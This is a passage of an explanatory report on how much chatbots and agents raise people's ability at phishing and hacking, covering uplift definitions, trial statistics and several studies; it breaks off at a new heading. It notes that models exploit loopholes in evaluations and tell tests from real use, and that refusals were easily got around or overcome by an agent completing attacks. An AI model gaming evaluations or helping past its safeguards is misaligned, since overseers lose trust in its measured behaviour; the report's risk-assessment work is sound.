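# How much chatbots help with phishing, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and what that means for access

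## What uplift means and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write letters and produce computer code. For several years, researchers, AI companies and governments have tried to measure how much a chatbot helps someone who wants to defraud people by email (phishing), break into computers or make a biological weapon. Companies now use the results when they decide how freely to release a new model.

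If a weak chatbot answers almost anything, what can its users do that they could not already do with a search engine, textbooks, forums and ordinary software? Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much a person's result on a task improves when they use a model, compared with doing the same task without it. The baseline is whatever the comparison group may use, usually the internet without a chatbot.

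Others define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, lists several definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance. The UK AI Safety Institute counted only help to bad actors in causing real harm. OpenAI, which seldom used the word, applied it to the improvement from one version of a model to the next. A company's claim of "no uplift" therefore means little until the reader knows what was being compared. The word also implies a gain, although people sometimes do no better with a model, or do worse.

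### Capability and permissiveness

Arguments about dangerous chatbots often confuse capability with permissiveness. Capability is the most a model can do, and therefore the most any user can get from it. Permissiveness is how rarely the model refuses requests, which determines how much of that capability a user can reach. A chatbot may be permissive because its maker designed it that way or because someone removed its safeguards.

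| | Refuses few requests | Refuses many requests |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | The user reaches everything the model has, much of which a search engine would also find | The user reaches part of a small stock |
| High capability | The user reaches everything, including help that no search engine gives | The help is there, and access to it depends on how well the refusals hold |

Shocking answers from a weak chatbot get attention, but they show only that the chatbot is permissive. If its instructions are wrong or too vague to follow, they don't help the user. A strong model that often refuses raises a different concern because its safety depends on those refusals. Such safeguards are often brittle, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

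Any claim that weak chatbots are harmless also needs a date, because what counts as weak changes as the best models improve. A model two years behind the best is as strong as the best model was two years ago. If that earlier model could give serious help with some harm, today's weak model can too, possibly without the refusals.

### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns a person doing a task, while marginal risk is the extra risk to society that a model creates beyond what existing tools, the internet and other available models already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. The procedure was designed for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and modify, but none of its steps depends on the weights being open. One of the paper's examples,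 software that automatically searches for security flaws, shows how the steps work.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they want to find flaws in other people's software.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and an attacker needs only one flaw where a defender must deal with all of them.
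3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same kind of tool on their own software, put several layers of protection around it, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk on top of all this. In February 2024 the authors knew of no malicious users who had succeeded in automating the search with an open-weight model.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever the model adds. Language models help defenders find flaws as well, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
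6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The assessment took for granted that defenders would keep the better tools and would spend money on using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for security flaws. They applied the same six steps to faked sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion, because open-weight models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person on a phone or laptop, and plausible defences were hard to find. The six steps remain more useful than the conclusions, since the one about security flaws is now more than two years old and relied on an absence of known cases, which could change quickly.

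The framework's steps also help explain why people who argued about misuse talked past each other. One group of researchers showed that an open-weight model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Another replied that the information was already on the internet. Both were right, but they were addressing different steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. They said none of the six could show by itself that risk had gone up, but did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that the framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it cannot settle whether to release the model, and that it does not cover harms nobody has thought of yet.

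Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that AI companies might use: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The same chatbot might help a good deal more than a search engine but no more than a rival product released last month. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether to compare models with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Critics object that a baseline made of rival models keeps rising. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that most evaluations still do not systematically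 compare models with a baseline.

### From uplift to added harm

Suppose 10 people in 100 complete a task without a model and 20 in 100 complete it with one. Uplift can be reported as the difference in success rate, which is 10 percentage points, or as the risk ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, or 2. A third measure is the time a model saves people who would have completed the task without it.

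Headlines often give risk increases as ratios, which can mislead. A doubling, for example, could be a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* recommends absolute figures for this reason. It gives the example that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people, the increase in heart attack deaths would be much worse.

To get from success rates to harm, one needs to know how many people try, how often, and what happens when they succeed:

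added harm per year = people who try × attempts each per year × change in chance of success × damage per success

In symbols, ΔH = N × A × (p₁ − p₀) × D, where p₀ is the chance of success without the model and p₁ is the chance with it. The table below applies this formula to two harms, using invented numbers throughout.

| | Petty online fraud | Attack that shuts down a hospital network |
|---|---|---|
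| People who try | 1,000 | 50 |
| Attempts each per year | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.2% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $200 | $50 million |
| Added harm per year | $20,000 | $50 million |

The model doubles the chance of success in both columns. In the fraud column, this means 100 more successful frauds a year at $200 each. In the hospital column, it means one more successful attack, but the added harm is 2,500 times as large. A trial that reported only that success doubled would not show this difference in harm.

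The simple formula holds the number of people and attempts fixed, but an AI model may change those too. Suppose it mainly saves fraudsters time, so that each makes 10,000 attempts a year instead of 100. With the doubled success rate, total losses rise from $20,000 to $4 million, and nearly all of the increase comes from the extra attempts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate all four factors twice, once for a world with little or no use of AI and once with it. Across the nine kinds of cyberattack they modelled, no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Their inputs are largely expert judgement, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but the result is a good reason to distrust any study that measures only success rates.

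Harm to the public usually takes a chain of tasks, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes, and a model helps with only some of them. The chance of completing a three-step attack is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second once the first has worked, times the chance of the third once both have. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 1% (again, invented numbers), the total is 0.2%. A model that makes the first step certain raises the total to 0.4%, while a model that raises only the third step's chance, from 1% to 10%, raises the total to 2%. Help with a step that most people could already manage does little to raise the total, however impressive the help looks, so it makes sense to ask which step a model improves before asking by how much.

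### How a human uplift trial works

The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare how people perform with and without the model. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose a threat and design a task based on it that people can safely attempt, such as writing a plan or breaking into a practice network. They recruit participants who resemble the attacker they are worried about, very often novices with little or no training in the field. They then randomly assign participants to use the model or to have only the internet. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time, and graders score the results without knowing which group each participant was in. Because the groups are random, differences in talent and motivation should roughly cancel out, so the researchers can attribute the remaining gap in results to the model.

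Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show how much researchers have to decide before an uplift study begins. Their study, run by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, examined plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They decided beforehand who counted as a non-expert (in three of the four fields, someone with at least one college course in the subject or a related one but no finished degree), which parts of a plan the graders would score, and what would count as a material improvement. One group planned without the model, a second planned with it from the start, and a third planned without it on one day and revised with it the next. The design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. However, nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model,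 so the comparison for improving a plan mixes the model's help with the benefit of another day's work.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what goes wrong in these trials, drawing on interviews with 16 people experienced in running them. Their studies covered biology, cybersecurity, medicine, software and other fields, and seven of the 16 looked at worst-case misuse in some way. Several of the difficulties also arise in other experiments. Real attackers do not volunteer, so students and professionals stand in for them, and their motives and tolerance for risk differ from those of attackers. A trial can also test only one or a few routes to the harm, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

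Other difficulties are specific to chatbots. Researchers can't keep chatbots away from the control group the way a drug company can withhold its drug, because anyone in the group can open one at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, adds that search engines now have AI built in, so even a control group that follows the rules may be getting some help from AI. Companies update models in the middle of a study, sometimes without notice, and one of the interviewees saw the same model begin to refuse more requests. Participants vary in how well they use a chatbot, and a complete beginner may get little out of a model that would help them considerably after six months of practice. Participants also know which group they are in, which may lead them to try harder or give up sooner.

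Of these problems, expectations can inflate the measured effect, while cheating in the control group, AI in the search results, unskilled prompting and new refusals all shrink it. A trial can therefore show a small effect for a model that would help a practised user more. Researchers can partly address these problems by fixing the model version, using restricted laptops, giving everyone a short training session, and offering an amnesty after the study to participants who admit to breaking the rules. Paskov and colleagues still conclude that no single trial can settle whether a system is safe, and that decisions should rest on several studies of different design.

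Small trials can also miss real effects. The studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Suppose a trial has two groups of 55 people, and the model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when a gap at least that large would appear less than one time in 20 if the model had no effect. With groups of 55, the observed gap must reach about 13 percentage points to qualify, but the true gap is only 10. Researchers would therefore miss the doubling about seven times in ten and report "no significant difference".

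A study should report the range of effects that fit its data. If 6 of 55 people succeed without the model and 11 of 55 with it, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points worse to about 22 points better, which is compatible with both no effect and a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the researchers would need around 200 people in each group. If the success rates were 1% and 2%, they would need around 2,300. Success rates this low are normal because dangerous tasks are mostly ones at which novices nearly always fail, and this is a serious problem for the whole method. Small trials can also overstate an effect. If the true gap in the example is 10 points, any statistically significant result must overstate it, because a 10-point gap is too small to reach significance with 55 people in each group.

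The *Principles and Guidelines* would tighten the test's cut-off for new causal claims from one in 20 to one in 200. This protects against false alarms, but in the example it would raise the number of people needed to about 330 per group. The trade-off looks doubtful for a question about safety, since a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly recommends that reports make clear what an experiment had the power to detect, which would already prevent a good deal of misreading. Another approach is to learn more from each participant. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* argues for combining numbers with close observation of how people work, such as how novices with a chatbot react when something goes wrong, because understanding how uplift happens suggests what to guard against.

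### What benchmarks and tests of agents add

Trials are slow and expensive, and most of what companies publish about a new model comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to the model alone. A benchmark shows what the model can produce when someone asks the right question in the right form, but not whether a novice would think of the question, notice a mistake in the answer or manage to act on it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that cheap early tests may point to a danger that more realistic ones fail to confirm. But researchers can rerun a benchmark on the next model in an afternoon, whereas a trial needs new participants.

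An agent test instead measures whether a model can finish a job with little or no human help, running commands and using tools itself over many steps. A model might do badly on such a test and still be a useful adviser to someone with skill. It might also do well while a trial of novices shows only modest uplift, if the novices asked it for advice but never handed it the work. Tests without human participants have their own weakness. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the strongest models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

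Murray and colleagues tried to link benchmark scores to harm by asking nine cybersecurity experts what a given score would imply for each factor in one of their attack models. The experts' estimates differed far more on quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than on the chance of success, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Trials and benchmarks also provide the least information about those quantities. Researchers recruit a trial's participants and tell them to try, so a trial cannot show how many people outside the laboratory would have tried.

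## What chatbots add to phishing

Phishing is easier to study than hacking or biological weapons because researchers can send thousands of harmless imitation emails and count the clicks. In most phishing, one generic message goes to many people. Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient, using details such as the person's job or interests, and takes much more work.

A phishing campaign has five stages, and a language model makes two of them much cheaper: learning about the targets and writing to them.

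| Stage | What the attacker has to do | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Collect addresses from staff directories and other public pages | Little, since ordinary software already does this |
| Learning about them | Search for each person and read the results | A few seconds of computing replace minutes of reading |
| Writing | Write one generic email, or a different one for each person | Little for a generic email, a great deal for tailored ones |
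| Sending | Set up credible sender addresses and get past mail filters | Little |
| Exploiting the click | Turn a click into a password, a payment or access to a network | Unknown, since neither of the trials below went this far |

A fraudster who sends everyone the same email only has to write it once and doesn't need to know anything about the recipients, so a chatbot saves little work unless the fraudster wants to personalise the emails.

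### A trial with 7,741 recipients

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested both kinds of phishing on employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular training in spotting phishing. The researchers' software searched the web for each employee's email address and kept the first five results. Language models then picked out the facts about that person, condensed them into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email containing a link. These were open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which ran on the researchers' own hardware and were much less capable than the best commercial models. The researchers read every email before it went out but removed only four.

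For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing personalised 100 emails by hand, using the same kind of public information and spending seven minutes on each. Other employees received a generic email, either a password-reset message based on the university's earlier training exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model.

About 3.9% of people who received a generic email clicked the link. The rate was 10.0% when models personalised the email and 24.2% when the researcher did. Web searches and computing for the automated version cost about $0.03 an email.

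The generic email from GPT-4o did no better than the human one (3.7% against 4.1%), so the gain came from easy personalisation rather than better prose. This is unsurprising, because a competent fraudster can polish a single template and use it thousands of times. But the comparison involved only two messages on different subjects, so it can't establish that models never write better generic emails. Czybik and colleagues cite two earlier trials. Model-written emails matched human ones in a trial at another university with about 9,000 recipients, and sometimes did better in a trial at several companies with nearly 37,000.

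The paper's claim that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate is overstated. Only 4,010 of the 7,741 employees, or 52%, had any public information linked to their address. The rest could only get generic emails, and they clicked less often than people with public information who got the same emails. Of the generic emails sent to 600 randomly chosen people with public information, 547 arrived and 32 led to a click, a rate of 5.9%. The comparable rate for model-personalised emails was 10.4%, above the published 10.0%, which counts emails that never arrived. Personalisation by models therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, or 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 7 points.

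More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided recipients into three groups by profile length. The click rates were 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did, which suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to greater caution. The researchers think the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the details that made the other emails convincing. If that is right, a better model might do much better with the same information.

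### What 10,000 emails would cost

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 employees resembling those in Braunschweig. About 5,180 of them would have enough public information for a personalised email, and the other 4,820 would get a generic one. The table below applies the trial's results to this list, using clicks per email sent because the attacker also pays for emails that never arrive.

| | Generic emails to everyone | Models personalise where possible | People personalise where possible |
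|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from the 5,180 with public information | 276 | 516 | 1,243 |
| Clicks from the other 4,820 | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| Total clicks | 421 | 661 | 1,388 |
| Extra clicks from personalising | – | 240 | 967 |
| Cost of personalising | – | $155 | 604 hours of work |
| Cost per extra click | – | $0.65 | 37 minutes of work |

The models add 240 clicks to the campaign, an increase of 57%, at 65 cents per extra click. Applying the headline rates of 3.9% and 10.0% to the entire list would give 610 extra clicks at 49 cents each, overstating the gain by a factor of two and a half. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the software, buying sender addresses and making use of the clicks.

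People still get far more clicks than models do, but 604 hours is about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, and a single graphics card could produce the same number of emails in under three days. A model can therefore help an attacker a great deal even though it writes clearly worse emails than a skilled person.

### Why a smaller trial found much higher rates

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (journal version June 2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report that more than half the recipients of automated emails clicked. They randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received an adapted spam message, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for those from a fully automated system, and 56% when people checked and corrected the system's work. The system used two commercial models,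 GPT-4o to research each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email, at about four cents per email.

The recipients probably account for much of the difference between the two trials. Heiding and colleagues recruited people in and around universities who had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The volunteers had also stated their affiliation and field of work, which made it easier to find the right person online and to offer something attractive, such as a chance to join a research project. The Braunschweig employees had supplied no such information. They had regular training in spotting phishing and were told at a briefing a week before the first emails to delete anything suspicious. Even plain spam did three times as well with the volunteers as generic emails did in Braunschweig. Stronger models and more thorough research may also have contributed,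 but the trials differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

Both sets of rates look high compared with those in ordinary phishing exercises. The median click rate for email simulations was 1.4% in Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, according to Keepnet (2026), which sells security training and contributed data to the report.

The two 54% click rates in the small trial are also weaker evidence that models match experts than they appear. With groups this small, the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts wrote about a cross-disciplinary project that would appeal to people in many fields, rather than researching each recipient. A formatting mistake also affected 11 of their 24 emails. Those emails happened to do better, with 72% of recipients clicking, compared with about 38% for the other 13. In Braunschweig, where the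 human writer and the models worked from the same kind of information, the human did more than twice as well.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether automated phishing is profitable. They assumed that the software costs $16,120 to build, that a successful fraud brings in $136, and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one. They took that range from sales rates on legitimate websites because nobody has credible figures for fraud. On these assumptions, an automated campaign breaks even at between 2,832 and 45,860 targets, depending on how many clicks lead to a successful fraud.

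These estimates rely on the 54% click rate. With the 10% rate from Braunschweig and everything else unchanged, the campaign needs about 16,000 targets to break even under the most favourable assumption. Under the least favourable one, each email costs about 9 cents and brings in about 8, so the attacker never breaks even. The paper's claim that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable deserves the same caution.

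Their wage figures can be used to price the 604 hours of human work in the table above. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, each extra click costs about $22. At the $2.25 they use as a global average, it costs about $1.41, only twice as much as with the models. The gap is probably wider, because a poorly paid writer might do worse than a senior phishing researcher. Still, a model saves much less for a gang with cheap labour than for one that would have to pay skilled wages.

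### Why a weak model is enough

Phishing emails read like ordinary business correspondence. The models in Braunschweig mostly wrote conference invitations, seminar announcements and proposals to work together, all of which academics routinely receive. Writing them requires no specialist knowledge, and the facts about the recipient come from the web. The only difficulty was that small models often produced poorly structured emails until the researchers trained them further on examples from GPT-4o.

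Failed attempts also cost a phisher very little. Nine out of ten recipients ignored the personalised emails, each of which cost the attacker three cents. A phisher who sends a clumsy email can write to the next person, whereas someone making a biological weapon could lose weeks of work to a single wrong instruction. An attacker often needs only one employee to click, so sending many emails makes up for a low success rate.

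Weak models are enough to make large-scale spear phishing practical, but better models would probably make it more effective. The human writer achieved 24.2%, which shows how much room for improvement there was, and Czybik and colleagues found in a small side test that ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models.

Refusals do little to prevent any of this. Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tried refused an open request for a phishing email, but the refusals were easy to get around, and the models never declined to research the targets. A good phishing email and a legitimate one can be identical except for the sender's intentions, so a chatbot that refused every email a fraudster could use would have to refuse a large share of normal office work. In the Braunschweig trial, the models ran locally, so no company could have cut off the attacker's access. A permissive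 chatbot therefore helps with phishing little more than a stricter one does.

### What clicks leave out

Both trials stopped at the click, so they did not measure how many people would have typed in a password, opened a malicious file or approved a payment. Clicking a link does not by itself cost anyone money, and some people click out of curiosity and then close the page.

The Braunschweig researchers also arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through. This probably had little effect on the results, because when they tested 3,949 of the emails against the filter, it flagged only one. The filter missed the rest because their text contained too few signs of phishing. Filters catch more phishing emails once a campaign is under way and the same sender details appear repeatedly.

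Language models can also help detect phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are far too few to establish the false-alarm rate, which could be as high as about 15% and make the filter unusable in an office. GPT-4o did much worse, catching only 15% of the automated emails from the trial. Checking 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

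Czybik and colleagues have more confidence in measures that limit the damage after somebody clicks. Organisations can restrict what each account may reach, open suspicious files in isolation and divide their networks so an intruder can't move freely. They can also require a second proof of identity at login, which makes a stolen password much less useful. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* points out that thieves may get around this check by stealing the digital token that keeps a user logged in. SpyCloud sells products against this kind of theft, but the point is sound. Training staff has produced mixed results in earlier studies, and a university can't realistically remove its employees' names and jobs from its website.

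None of the login measures would stop an employee from paying a false invoice they believe is real. Confirming the request through another channel, such as a phone call to a known number, helps, as does acting quickly if the money has already gone. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), an FBI recovery team froze $679 million of more than $1.1 billion in attempted thefts in 2025.

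### How much harm "only phishing" does

Phishing and spoofing, the FBI's category for deceptive emails, texts and calls, was the most common internet crime complaint in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), with 191,561 reports. Victims reported losing $216 million to it, about $1,100 per complaint and only 1% of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime. These small losses seem at first to support people who think weak chatbots are harmless, who sometimes say that such chatbots are good only for phishing.

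But most of the harm from deceptive messages appears under other headings. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, or takes over a real account, and persuades an employee to send money. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of this kind, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Kirschner (2026) notes in *FBI Report* that thieves can also use accounts stolen through phishing for identity theft and further fraud. The FBI puts losses from ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, at $32 million. That figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no losses.

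Phishing can also be the first step of a larger attack on an organisation, although it is far from the only one. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw and 13% with stolen or misused login details. People still played some part in 62% of breaches, by falling for a trick or making a mistake. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes a shift from email towards voice calls and other approaches by phone, which neither of the two trials tested.

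It is much less clear how much of this harm is due to AI. In 2025 the FBI began to track complaints that mention AI, and it counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Only about $30 million came from business email compromise, although the FBI warns that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding emails in an executive's name. The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the message that deceived them. But the figures also include some frauds that would have succeeded without AI, so they don't measure how much AI added to the losses.

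Even a small uplift could do a lot of damage, because the losses are already so large. If chatbots raised losses from business email compromise by just 1%, victims would lose another $30 million a year, counting only those who complain to the FBI. The 57% increase in clicks in the example above would not raise losses by 57%, though, because criminals also need people to keep up the deception and accounts to move the money through, and cheaper emails provide neither. Some of the largest operations may gain relatively little from cheaper writing. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

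## What chatbots and agents add to hacking

Breaking into an organisation's computers takes a series of steps, known as an attack chain. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* lists steps that recur in different kinds of attack. The intruder prepares computers to work from, picks a target, and gets in by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. This often gives access only to an ordinary account, so the intruder then looks for wider privileges and moves from machine to machine until reaching something worth stealing or disabling.

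Failure is worse for an intruder than for a phisher, because an intruder who gets stuck halfway through an attack may have gained nothing from the earlier steps. Hacking also requires interpreting the result of each command before choosing the next, so a model that only writes well is of little use.

### Advising and acting

A chatbot helps with hacking by giving advice. The user describes a situation, gets an explanation or some code, tries it and reports the result. This may go on for hours, and the user has to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. An agent enters the commands and reads the results itself. Its user may only have to state the goal, so a lack of skill matters much less. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes this as a separation between the ability to attack and the skill that attacking used to require.

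At the start of 2026, agents still seemed too unreliable to help hackers much. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI could help with several steps of an attack but could not carry out a whole one, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Within months, agents were completing whole attacks in tests, though under easier conditions than most real intruders face.

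### A trial of chatbots with 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, commissioned RAND to find out how much chatbots help non-experts with hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of the 157 participants could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of these were among the best available when the trial began.

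The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Everyone worked on practice systems. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and included three complete attack chains of differing difficulty.

An earlier study by Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), is harder to interpret because it didn't use separate groups. In it, 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and the Llama 3 405B model. Because everyone used the model second, any improvement could have come from practice, and any decline from tiredness or a harder challenge.

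In the RAND trial, AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest chain, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it, while the difference for technical participants was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. Suppose half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and 8 finished without AI and 15 with it (invented numbers that give the same gap). The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 points worse to 38 points better, so the result would not show that giving novices chatbots is harmless. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence that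 novices benefit more "limited".

On the harder chains, both groups scored close to zero, so comparing them reveals little about uplift. But the test still shows that people with little training couldn't carry out these attacks, even with some of the best chatbots of 2025 and up to eight hours to try.

### Help at the start of the chain

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step.

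Early help may do little to raise the chance of completing an attack, but it could lead more people to try. People who would have given up after ten minutes at an unfamiliar command line might instead spend a weekend on it, and some would eventually learn enough to do damage. Because of this possibility, the researchers recommend that AI companies try to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that security teams prepare for more persistent ones.

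Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because the comparison excludes everyone who failed. For example, if AI helps some weaker participants finish slowly who would otherwise have failed, they lower the AI group's average speed even though they benefited most.

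Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured what novices could get from chatbots with ordinary safeguards, and an equally capable but more permissive chatbot might have saved them more time. It probably wouldn't have got many of them through the harder chains, because almost everyone failed those even though half had met no refusals. This comparison is imperfect, though, because people who made less progress may have asked fewer questions that a model would refuse.

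*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, measured partial progress. It looked at attackers with little skill who usually depend on tools made by others. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code from mid-2025 models and some with only the internet.

Novices with the models' code got 0.88 steps further on average than novices without it (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The researchers also calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight results. They estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%. Since 50% would mean no effect, this second analysis is consistent with the code making no difference.

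The two analyses point in the same direction, and counting steps can reveal a gain that counting completed attacks would miss. But extra steps matter only to the extent that they bring an attacker closer to finishing. Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap between themselves and the best. Some of this may be chance, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, whatever tools they use.

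Together, the two studies suggest that the chatbots of 2025 gave novices modest help at the beginning of an attack. Refusals slowed some people down, but lack of skill was the larger obstacle.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver retrieves a hidden piece of text to prove that a break-in succeeded.

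The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve. The models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only when processes stopped responding. The models were publicly available, and straightforward instructions were enough for the agent to finish every challenge despite any refusals.

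This is a sharp reversal, but the later study tested newer models and had them do the work themselves instead of advising a person.

| | A person does the work with a chatbot's advice | An agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2025 | Almost everyone failed the harder chains | RAND reported no test |
| Models from early 2026 | RAND reported no test | The agent solved every challenge |

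The untested combinations matter for policy. If GPT-5 could already have solved the challenges as an agent, the chatbot trial underestimated the danger at the time because it tested the wrong form of use. If it could not, the improvement came from newer models. AISI has run successive models as agents under similar conditions and seen large gains, which is good evidence that newer models are much better even when the form of use stays the same. Newer models and their use as agents probably both contributed to RAND's result, but nobody has measured how much each did.

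RAND also didn't run a second trial with novices. It inferred from what the agent did for researchers that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That inference is reasonable because the researchers contributed so little. If novices can hand over the whole job, their success rate should approach the agent's, which on the harder chains would mean going from almost nobody succeeding to almost everybody. Some people would still have trouble installing the software or notice too late that the agent had stalled, although, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, a chatbot can help with the installation.

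The targets were also easier than a real organisation would be. The designer of a capture-the-flag exercise makes sure it has a solution, and nobody was watching these systems or trying to throw the intruder out. In at least one case, an agent saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. This might make the figures for cost and speed look slightly too good. It also suggests that an organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may leave the next attacker a short cut.

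Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many systems with known, unrepaired flaws "very soon, if not now". Their evidence is stronger for this claim than for any about well-defended organisations. Unskilled attackers used to need someone else to write the malicious code for a known flaw, but an agent can now write and run it on demand.

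The result also weakens the argument that a chatbot is safe if it is much less capable than the best ones. The models RAND used were not the strongest of their time, since Anthropic had already shown its more capable Mythos Preview to selected users. A permissive model as strong as the ones RAND used would count as weak by the standards of 2027 but would still be a serious tool for breaking into neglected systems.

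### Agents on a simulated company network

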